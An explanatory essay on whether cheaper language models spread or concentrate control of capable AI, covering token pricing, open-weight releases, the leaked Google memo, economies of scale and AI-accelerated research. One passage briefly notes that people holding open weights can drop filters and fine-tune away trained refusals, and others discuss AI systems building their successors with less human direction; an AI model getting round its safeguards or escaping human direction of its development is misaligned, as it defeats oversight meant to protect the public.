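# Cheap language models and who controls capable AI

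## What it means for a language model to become a commodity

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write software, search through documents, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best models cost a great deal to build, but any given level of ability gets cheaper to run each year. In 2020, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). In early 2026, a comparable or better model cost 10 cents for the same amount, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices across the industry.

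People often say that language models are becoming a commodity, but they disagree about who will gain power as a result. Some think everyone will soon have capable AI, others that the leading AI companies will keep the part that matters, and others that chipmakers and software firms will end up in control. They disagree partly because "cheaper" and "control" can each mean several things.

### How developers build, run and sell a model

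A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts these numbers whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, says that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the field's word for calculation and for the chips that supply it. A single answer needs only a tiny amount, though it takes more when the model writes out intermediate reasoning first, as many recent models do.

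Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for the rarer releases that include the training data and code, which others would need to repeat the work. The frontier is the highest level of ability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Closed models usually get there first, and the lag is the time until an open-weight model reaches the same level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at under a year.

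Several techniques make inference cheaper, and they work in different ways.

- **Distillation** trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which often yields a small model with much of the large one's skill. It needs a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot by itself move the frontier.
- **Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 at 4 bits.
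- **A mixture of experts** is a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights, the active parameters. The whole model must still fit in memory, but each token needs far less calculation. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, report that many Chinese developers use it to get more from the limited compute that US export controls leave them.
- **Specialised chips** suit AI models and little else. The extreme case is a chip with one particular model built into its circuits.

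Customers pay for language models in three main ways. A person can subscribe to an app for a monthly fee. Businesses and programmers more often pay by the token, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Customers can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, paying for machines and electricity but not per token. Hosting companies run open-weight models on a larger scale and sell the output.

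A model with a lower price per token can cost more per job if it generates more tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model, then the company's most capable, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a lawyer asks it to summarise a 3,000-word contract in 300 words. The contract is about 4,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents. The summary is only 400 tokens, but the model might also generate 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which the lawyer never sees and OpenAI bills as output. The output would then cost 12 cents and the whole job 16 cents. A rival model at half the price per token would cost 18 cents for the same job if it generated 6,000 tokens of reasoning.

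### Why interchangeable sellers end up near cost

A commodity is a product whose sellers are interchangeable to the buyer. A miller who wants wheat of a certain grade does not care which farm grew it. Gold is a commodity despite its high price, and a cheap product is not a commodity if only one company sells it.

Interchangeability puts pressure on the seller's margin. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand explained why in 1883, and his reasoning fits hosting companies well. Suppose two companies, North and South, run the same open-weight model. Each spends 40 cents to produce a million tokens and charges $1. Customers want 1,000 million tokens a day and split evenly, so each company sells 500 million and makes a daily profit of $300. If North cuts its price to 99 cents, every customer moves to North, and its profit rises to $590. South now earns nothing, so it offers 98 cents. Each company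 has the same reason to undercut the other at any price above 40 cents. The cuts stop at 40 cents, because a company would lose money on each token if it charged less and lose all its customers if it charged more.

Those 40 cents are the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Two sellers are enough to drive the price down to that level. A seller can still make a profit if its costs are lower than its rival's. If South finds better chips and cuts its cost to 30 cents, it can charge just under 40, take the whole market and keep nearly 10 cents on every million tokens.

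If a company that trains its own models charges a price equal to marginal cost, it covers inference but recovers none of the hundreds of millions it has already spent on training.

Few markets behave this way. Bertrand's argument assumes identical products, buyers who see every price, sellers with enough capacity to serve everyone, and no collusion. It also assumes that switching costs, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier, are close to zero. In CACM's *The Commoditization of LLMs* (2024), the software engineer Dhiren Navani argued that switching costs are low for language models because people address all of them in ordinary English, though a model with a long memory of its customer would be harder to leave. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, goes further and calls inference an unusually pure case of Bertrand's conditions. Prices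 were still above running costs by then. *Ways to think about token pricing* cites widely reported gross margins of 40 to 50 percent on inference, before the cost of training the next model, and a 50 percent margin means a price of twice the running cost.

Open-weight hosting should be the easiest place to find a commodity, since the sellers start from the same file. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, each from several hosts. For one small Llama model, originally released by Meta, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. All five hosts of that model scored 100 percent on a simple classification task, so paying more bought no accuracy there, but their scores on mathematics ran from 56 to 85 percent. Hosts quantise models differently and run different software, and buyers can't tell from the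 price how much accuracy is lost. Across the larger tests, higher prices went with faster answers but not with more accurate ones. Hosting these models is therefore close to a commodity business for easy work, but for harder work buyers have to measure accuracy first, and those who don't make it easier for hosts to charge very different prices.

### Three claims about cheapness

"AI is becoming a commodity" can mean that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, that rival models become interchangeable, or that the best available model gets cheaper. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

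In an invented example, the best model on the market this year, Alder, can fix simple faults in a program and costs $10 per million tokens. Next year a small model called Birch does everything Alder could for $1. A new best model, Cedar, also appears that year at $30, and it can write the whole program. The price of Alder's level of ability has fallen by 90 percent, while the price of the best model has tripled. A firm that only needs simple faults fixed is far better off, but one whose competitor has just bought access to Cedar may not feel that AI has become cheaper.

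Whether a model is interchangeable with others is also separate from whether it is cheap. If only one company sells anything like Birch, Birch is cheap but not a commodity. If three companies sell models as good as Cedar and each spends $28 to produce a million tokens, the best model is close to a commodity but still expensive.

Real prices follow a similar pattern. OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-range model, and $2 for the newer GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the range, cost five times as much as GPT-6 Sol, so customers who wanted the best model still paid a steep premium even though the mid-range price had halved.

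Average prices make the claims even harder to assess. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41 percent since March, to 68 cents. It described tokens as starting to be priced like a commodity, "as interchangeable as salt or wheat". The figures came from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, whose chief economist attributed the fall to both price cuts and customers moving to simpler models. A customer who moves from the best model to a middling one lowers the average even if no seller changes its prices. In the same data, businesses paid Anthropic about 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48. Interchangeable goods would not normally sell at such different prices, although the two companies' customers may also have been choosing different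 grades of model.

### Four kinds of control

"Control of AI" also covers several separate questions. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people used the term "democratising AI" to mean at least four things, which were wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and a wider say in governance. The questions about control are similar: who can build a capable model, who can run one, who sets the terms on which others use it, and who collects the profit.

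A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as its hardware lasts, and the developer cannot take the model back. But the hospital could not have built the model itself, so if it wants a better one, it depends on someone with a very large budget to train one and give it away.

The seller of a closed model sets the terms directly, since it can raise the price, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. Open-weight developers try to set terms through licences. DeepSeek's licence allows nearly any use, whereas Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell inference to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these conditions. Terms are also hard to enforce once other people have the weights. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers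 in 2023, and that somebody leaked them to the public within a week.

The company that builds a technology may not be the one that profits from it. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing. The article describes a similar danger for AI developers, which have to put whatever they earn from inference into the next training run because their rivals will catch up if they stop.

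These kinds of control can conflict. Seger and colleagues point out that a public with a real say over AI might vote to restrict access to some models, which would leave fewer people able to build on them. Giving everyone the ability to run a capable model therefore does not necessarily give everyone a say in what happens with it.

### Three views and the questions that divide them

The *spread view* is that capable models will become available to nearly everyone, because each level of ability the leading models reach soon appears in an open-weight model that ordinary organisations can afford to run. On this view, a model somewhat behind the leaders is also good enough for most purposes.

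The *concentration view* is that the best models, and the power they give, will stay with a few developers. The economic argument for it, as summarised in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), is that developers have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and that users' data helps the leader build a better model and so win more users. The paper rejects this argument.

The *shift view* is that models lose their scarcity value and control moves to the suppliers of chips, data centres or products. In Narayanan and Kapur's version, model developers avoid losing control by moving into products that customers find hard to leave.

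The views are partly about different things. People who expect spread mostly have in mind who can run a model, people who expect concentration are thinking of who can build the best one, and the shift view is largely about profit and terms. So more than one of them could turn out right, with year-old abilities everywhere and the newest in a few hands. Where they do conflict, the conflict comes down to six questions:

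1. How fast does a given ability get cheaper, and how much of the fall comes from smaller models?
2. What do specialised chips change, and who can get them?
3. How many months do the leading developers stay ahead of open-weight models?
4. Does greater spending buy a lasting lead in ability, or only an earlier arrival?
5. Do buyers in practice treat rival models as interchangeable?
6. If dangerous abilities reach open-weight models some months late, does the delay protect anyone?

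## The case that capable models will spread to everyone

The first well-known statement of the view that capable models will spread to everyone is an internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, argued in it that Google and OpenAI were both losing the competition in language models to hobbyists and university groups, who were improving models that anyone could download. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, published the memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), with a note saying it disagreed with the memo. Bloomberg identified Sernau as the writer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI*. A "moat" is an advantage that keeps competitors out, a term Fortune (2023) attributed to the investor Warren Buffett.

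### Sernau's memo and Hassabis's reply

Sernau's evidence came from the weeks after someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Within nine days a programmer got the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer. A day later another programmer was fine-tuning it on a single gaming graphics card. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples, to teach it a task or change how it answers.

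Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this cheap. A model's weights sit in large tables. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which is 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains two thin ones beside it, one with 4,000 rows and 4 columns, the other with 4 rows and 4,000 columns. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized table of corrections, but training adjusts only 32,000 numbers, 500 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100. He also stressed that updates stack, so one person can teach a model to follow instructions and another can add dialogue on top. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these updates each time, and he concluded that quick, cheap work on small models would overtake such a company.

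*Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a chart from the memo showing how GPT-4 graded the answers of several models, with ChatGPT set at 100 percent. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68. Two weeks later a fine-tuned version called Alpaca reached 76, and a week after that another, Vicuna, reached 92, one point behind Google's own Bard. Vicuna cost $300 to train. Sernau himself called the grading method suspect. He trusted the results for Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley, more because people had compared its answers with ChatGPT's. They preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but that figure counts every tie in Koala's favour.

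He also thought Google had no secrets worth keeping. Its researchers often left for other companies and took what they knew with them, and outsiders could now afford to do serious research. Google and OpenAI kept their models closed partly to control how people used them, but he wrote that "this control is a fiction", because anyone they refused could use a free model instead. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and lead the open community.

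Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, responded to the memo in July in an interview with Patel (2023), *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*. He said that he had not read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions. He argued that Google and DeepMind had produced many of the field's breakthroughs over the previous decade, and he would bet on them to produce the next ones. Sernau could have accepted that Google would make the next breakthroughs and still expected everyone else to catch up soon afterwards. It was harder for him to accommodate Hassabis's other point, that people who could never build a powerful system might still adapt a published one to do harm. Hassabis thought open release was acceptable with the models of 2023 and expected the question to become serious as models improved.

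### Which predictions came true

Sernau was right about small models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, writes in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with only 4 billion parameters arguably beats the original ChatGPT. The big American companies also now follow part of Sernau's advice. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

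Sernau was wrong about who would build the good open models. Well-funded companies train the strongest open-weight models of 2026 from scratch, at great size, rather than adding $100 updates to a shared base. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to Park (2026). The Google model that Sernau thought too cumbersome to compete had 540 billion. He also named Meta as the one clear winner, because everyone was improving its model for free. In Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight releases, Meta's last entry is from July 2024, and all four entries for 2026 are Chinese.

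The least accurate of his predictions was the commercial one, that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 percent of the revenue. On Mozilla's figures, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. Some of that gap comes from people who run open models on their own machines and pay nobody for tokens, but most of the money still goes to restricted models.

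Open models have not eclipsed OpenAI either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a ranking from 1 September in which the top four models are closed and the next four are open. Sernau set no date, so he may still be right, but he wrote as if it would take months.

### The argument in 2026

Today's version of the spread view can do without the hobbyists. It rests on five premises:

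1. The techniques for building capable models become known outside the companies that invent them.
2. A given ability needs less compute each year, both to train and to run.
3. Someone who has a model with that ability publishes its weights.
4. Nobody can recall published weights.
5. Most tasks do not need the best model.

Because the techniques are known and the compute required is falling, more organisations could build a model as good as last year's best. Once one of them publishes such a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Nobody can take it back, so the stock of capable free models only grows. If these models are good enough for most work, nearly everyone will have the AI they need.

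The case depends most on models being published. Without that, cheaper compute and leaked techniques would lead to more companies selling closed models. Customers would have more choice and probably lower prices, but they would still be renting models on the sellers' terms.

The premise about techniques is in some doubt. Distillation used to need little more than a stronger model's answers. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the valuable part is now the simulated workplaces where models learn long tasks by reinforcement learning, attempting each task many times and getting a reward for success. Developers can hide these more easily because customers don't see them. Lambert also expects closed models to pull ahead in fields such as law and medicine, where much of the useful material is not on the public web. But staff still change jobs and take their knowledge with them, so these obstacles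 seem more likely to slow the spread of techniques than to stop it.

### Who will keep publishing

Some companies have business reasons to publish models that cost a fortune to train. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, tied the release of GLM-5.2 to customers put off by rising American prices. Zhipu sells a subscription for a tenth of what Anthropic's premium plans cost. Free weights are good advertising for it, because most people would rather pay a little for a working service than set up a 744-billion-parameter model themselves. Nvidia gains whenever anyone builds on an open model, because doing so requires chips.

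Lambert thinks these reasons are weak. In his view, only Nvidia has an obviously good one, and most of the rest are acting from hope, principle or generosity. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that Chinese developers would run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later.

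Governments could also restrict access to open models. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. Washington considered a ban on open models that summer and decided against it. Lambert believes no national ban could work, because training a near-frontier model costs little compared with deploying one on a large scale. If the United States stopped publishing such models, some other state would pay for one and release it.

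That argument is persuasive for older abilities, because only one organization anywhere in the world has to publish a model that has them, and the cost of doing so falls every year. A public consortium in Switzerland has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. There are few potential publishers of models with the newest abilities, and most are Chinese companies whose funding is uncertain and whose government may be reconsidering open releases. If they stopped, free models would still be available but would become increasingly outdated.

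### Why nobody can take a published model back

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. Within days, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and promised "technical access without borders".

Zhipu could not withdraw GLM-5.2 now if it wanted to, because an open-weight model is a file that other people can store on their own machines. The developer can delete its own copy and ask the big download sites to do the same, but it can't reach the copies on those machines. If it finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

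Licences do not keep released models under their developers' control. According to Lambert, the licence for early versions of Gemma allowed Google to restrict use remotely, but that clause has no effect on a disconnected computer whose owner ignores it. Google has since released Gemma 4 under a standard permissive licence. Even in 2023, people who had improved LLaMA could share their LoRA updates separately from Meta's weights, and Sernau noted that Meta's licence therefore did not cover the updates.

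This is the most secure of the five premises, and supporters and critics of open weights both rely on it.

### How much work needs the best model

The weakest premise is that most tasks do not need the best model, though some good evidence supports it. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, expects open-weight models to become "good enough" to help with most kinds of work. His example in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025) is a Qwen model that runs on a good laptop and scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one index of benchmarks. When Mozilla asked some 1,400 developers what made open models difficult to use, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure and only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

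Mozilla also used data from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, to work out where a closed model's lead makes a difference. It concluded that the lead matters only for tasks of about eight to twelve hours, because both open and closed models could do shorter tasks and neither could do longer ones. But twelve hours is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time, which is a low standard for work that anyone depends on. The upper limit also rises with every new closed model.

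But how capable a model someone needs can depend on what others are using. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work graded by experts, which means graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63 of 100 comparisons. Kimi K3 is fine for someone who wants a decent market summary, but that gap may matter a great deal to someone whose competitor uses Fable. The same is true for a company defending its software against an attacker with a better model. Buyers pay about twelve times as much for closed models, which suggests that they use them for the work they care about most.

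So the premise holds for most tasks, but it is much less convincing for the tasks that determine who has power over whom.

### What people hope to gain

Mozilla hopes people will be "owners, not renters" of AI. Its report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. No company was likely to offer either tool as a service, and users don't have to send their data to a company. Both tools are much narrower, however, than the models that the leading companies compete over.

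Lambert's hopes for open models are more about science and politics. He thinks students and outside researchers learn what these systems do by using open models, and he doubts that one group can be trusted to govern the technology safely. If open models caught up completely, he writes in Interconnects, profits might collapse in an economic catastrophe for the AI industry, but the balance of power would be more stable in the long run. He expects closed models to stay ahead, which is why he wants open ones to exist.

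Raffel worries that companies selling AI labour will collect the wages of the people it replaces, and concedes that putting the same models on everybody's laptop would not prevent this. Raffel instead proposes a model fitted to one person's voice, tastes and work habits, and an employer could get that model only by hiring the person. This depends on the model being hard to steal and on employers not building their own version from the emails and documents they already hold. Raffel does not say what would stop employers from doing so.

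Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued in a staff memo seen by Bloomberg that safety comes from broad participation and oversight, not from technical barriers. This is a familiar argument for open-source software, where many independent readers find flaws that a small team misses. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, similarly warned that a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers.

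Most of these people would profit if others believed them. Zhipu's models spread abroad because they were free, and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to everyone. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Self-interest is a reason to check the arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### The same prediction as a warning

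Other people accept nearly the whole argument and are alarmed by it. Their version does not need the weak premise about most tasks. If techniques spread, compute gets cheaper and somebody always publishes, then sooner or later someone will publish a model that can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and nobody will be able to withdraw that ability afterwards.

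Safeguards on an open model are a poor substitute for being able to withdraw it. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate filters. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals the developer trained in. Raffel, who is otherwise hopeful, counts this as the greater worry and doubts that anyone can make an open model fully resistant to tampering. He thinks it is more realistic to make tampering require so much compute that it is rarely worth the trouble.

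If models cannot be controlled after publication, control has to come earlier. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Three days later it published its own position, which *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Such a crackdown would slow the spread of techniques without restricting publication. It would also protect Anthropic's own products from imitators.

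In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert recalled that people called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. He took Mythos more seriously because the weaknesses in the world's software are real, whereas the fears about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical. But he cautioned that outsiders did not yet know exactly what Mythos could do. He allowed that the risk of cyberattacks might make publishing weights hard to defend, but argued that a national ban would still fail because another country would publish instead.

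More reassuringly, he points out that far more people can download a very large model than can run it. He guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos might need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day. That rules out a teenager with a laptop, but not a well-funded group. And if a given ability does need less compute each year, the cost of running a model that has it will keep falling.

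## The case that the best models stay with a few developers

The best models could stay with a few developers even if free models soon have last year's abilities. The economic argument that they will starts with the cost of developing a frontier model.

### Economies of scale and scope

Vipra and Korinek (2023) made this argument in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, partly in answer to Sernau's memo. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, but thought the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer could supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

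The main reason for expecting the best models to stay with a few developers was economies of scale. Training costs the same however many tokens the developer later sells, so the average cost of a token falls as sales rise. Suppose two companies, Large and Small, each spend $1 billion training equally good models and then $1 to produce each batch of a million tokens. Over the life of its model, Large sells a billion batches and Small sells 100 million. Training adds $1 per batch for Large and $10 for Small, so their average costs are $2 and $11. At a price of $3, Large makes $1 billion and Small loses $800 million. A third company that could match Large might still stay out, because competition between equals would push the price down towards the $1 running cost.

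Cheaper inference increases Small's relative disadvantage. If the running cost drops to 10 cents, the average cost per batch becomes $1.10 for Large and $10.10 for Small, so Small spends about nine times as much as Large, up from five and a half times. Small could instead train a model for $100 million. At the original running cost of $1, its average cost would then be $2, the same as Large's, but its model would probably be worse. Vipra and Korinek predicted roughly this market, in which a few companies set the price of the best models and many others compete for the remaining customers.

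Economies of scope add to the advantage. They exist when one company can serve several uses for less than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek point out that the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code. A company that trained a frontier model only for travel agents would have to recover the whole cost from them.

Frontier developers also need skills and knowledge that are hard to buy. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a new company has to hire them away from the leaders, whereas many engineers can build a slightly less capable model. Developers had also become secretive by 2023, and OpenAI would not disclose even the size of GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek cited later research on the kind of cheap fine-tuned models that had impressed Sernau. It found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT could copy its answers to general questions but lacked its breadth. Vipra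 and Korinek considered the better training data that a leader gets from its users a minor advantage.

Vipra and Korinek thought a leader would have to keep spending on research, products and distribution to stay ahead. In 2023, they named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models. The same companies have stayed near the front, and in November 2026 the top two models on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* came from Anthropic and OpenAI. But no monopoly has formed, and OpenAI has lost the clear lead it had in 2023. Vipra and Korinek had allowed for a small group of leaders instead of a single one. The difference matters for control because a customer whom one leading developer turns away can go to another.

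### How cheaper training helps the richest developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why poorer developers might not catch up even if training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Better chips give more calculation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each calculation. If *f*ₜ(*i*) is the performance of the best model that a developer can train at time *t* by spending *i* dollars on compute, then progress in chips and algorithms means that *f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) is greater than *f*ₜ(*i*) for every budget *i*.

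The *access effect* of this progress is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time. Training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test called ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year. The same progress that brings an old ability within reach of poorer developers therefore gives richer developers better models.

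Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers of different sizes and an ability they call Capability X, which appears once a model's performance passes some level. With invented budgets, for example, a leading developer could spend $1 billion on training, a mid-sized company $100 million and a university group $10 million. At the start, a model with Capability X would cost $10 billion, so nobody has one. The cost then falls by 90% at each step.

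| Step | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody |
| 1 | $1 billion | The leading developer |
| 2 | $100 million | The mid-sized company as well |
| 3 | $10 million | All three |

By step 3, Capability X has spread to everyone in the example. But the leading developer still has $1 billion to spend, which now pays for a hundred times the training that Capability X requires. Its advantage in resources over the university group is exactly what it was at the start. It also had Capability X to itself between steps 1 and 2. (How much extra ability a hundred times the training buys is a separate question, and the answer could be "not much".)

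This simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from new chips and algorithms, and developers have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. Leading developers have increased their spending, from about $4.6 million of compute for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. They also keep their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips. All three practices widen their lead.

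The case for the spread view is stronger if we drop the assumption that everyone trains their own models. If the mid-sized company publishes its weights at step 2, the university group gets Capability X a step early and spends nothing on training. Open-weight releases can therefore greatly shorten the wait, but they can't put the group ahead of a developer that trains a better model and keeps it closed.

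### Using the best model to build the next one

The performance effect keeps a rich developer ahead but does not widen its lead. A further argument is that the lead will widen, because a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. A better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model, and developers who start slightly behind fall further behind.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described this process in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By then, according to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. In the most extreme of their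 scenarios, as The Decoder summarises it, only compute limits the pace of progress, which would favour whoever had the most compute.

In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how fast the work gets done.

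Narayanan, whose *Up the Stack* supports the shift view, warned against reading more into the chart. He noted that the level for full autonomy was still at zero. He also said that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects people will still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to hand over to AI.

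When AI speeds up the work of a developer's staff, research speeds up by less, because it also involves waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for staff work and five for experiments. If AI makes the staff five times as fast, the project takes six weeks. Even if the staff work took no time, the project would still take five. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes about a fivefold speedup of staff work. An earlier estimate by Anthropic implied a speedup closer to fortyfold. AI could also reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, so that fewer were needed.

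METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is the closest look at actual speed. Over 11 weeks, METR's team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

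METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI research over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their own research organisation, including planning research projects, the best two scored 65 percent on average (*We tried to automate Epoch*). When Epoch AI tested newer models in November, none met the standard it sets for employees. The best models therefore already seem to speed up research a good deal, but they can't yet replace researchers.

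None of these measurements shows that any developer's lead is growing. Anthropic's 26 percent and the METR estimate each cover one company, and a company can double its pace while catching up with others. Rivals have capable models of their own, and a method that saves compute is most useful to a developer that is short of it. The feedback widens a lead only if the leader's research tools are much better than anything its rivals can build or rent. A leader could bring that about by using its newest model internally for some months before selling it. Anthropic has unreleased models, and METR reviewed data on them. Anthropic also protects its research findings. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

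Revenue creates another, simpler feedback, which doesn't depend on AI systems becoming good researchers. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps to train a better model. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. If Large, in the earlier example, sells ten times as many tokens, it can spend $10 billion on its next model without raising its average cost. But revenue helps a developer only if competition leaves some of it over after running costs.

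### Who controls the leading developers

If a few companies keep the best models, the people who run those companies have unusual power. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the company's board, and stockholders elect the rest.

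Investors who think Anthropic is moving too slowly can sell their shares, but stockholders can't replace most of the board. That protects the company from shareholders who would trade safety for profit, a real danger in a business with such high fixed costs. It also weakens one of the usual ways to correct reckless or mistaken executives, leaving that job mostly to the trust. Barring trustees from holding stock removes a financial motive, but it doesn't give customers or the public a say in the trustees' decisions.

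Outside checks would have to come mainly from governments. Vipra and Korinek suggested regulating leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. They also saw a possible benefit in having few developers, because companies facing less competition might spend more on safety and release models less hastily. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments can deal with the most severe risks by overseeing the few largest developers, at least until the access effect gives others the same abilities. The United States was able to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026 because one company held the weights.

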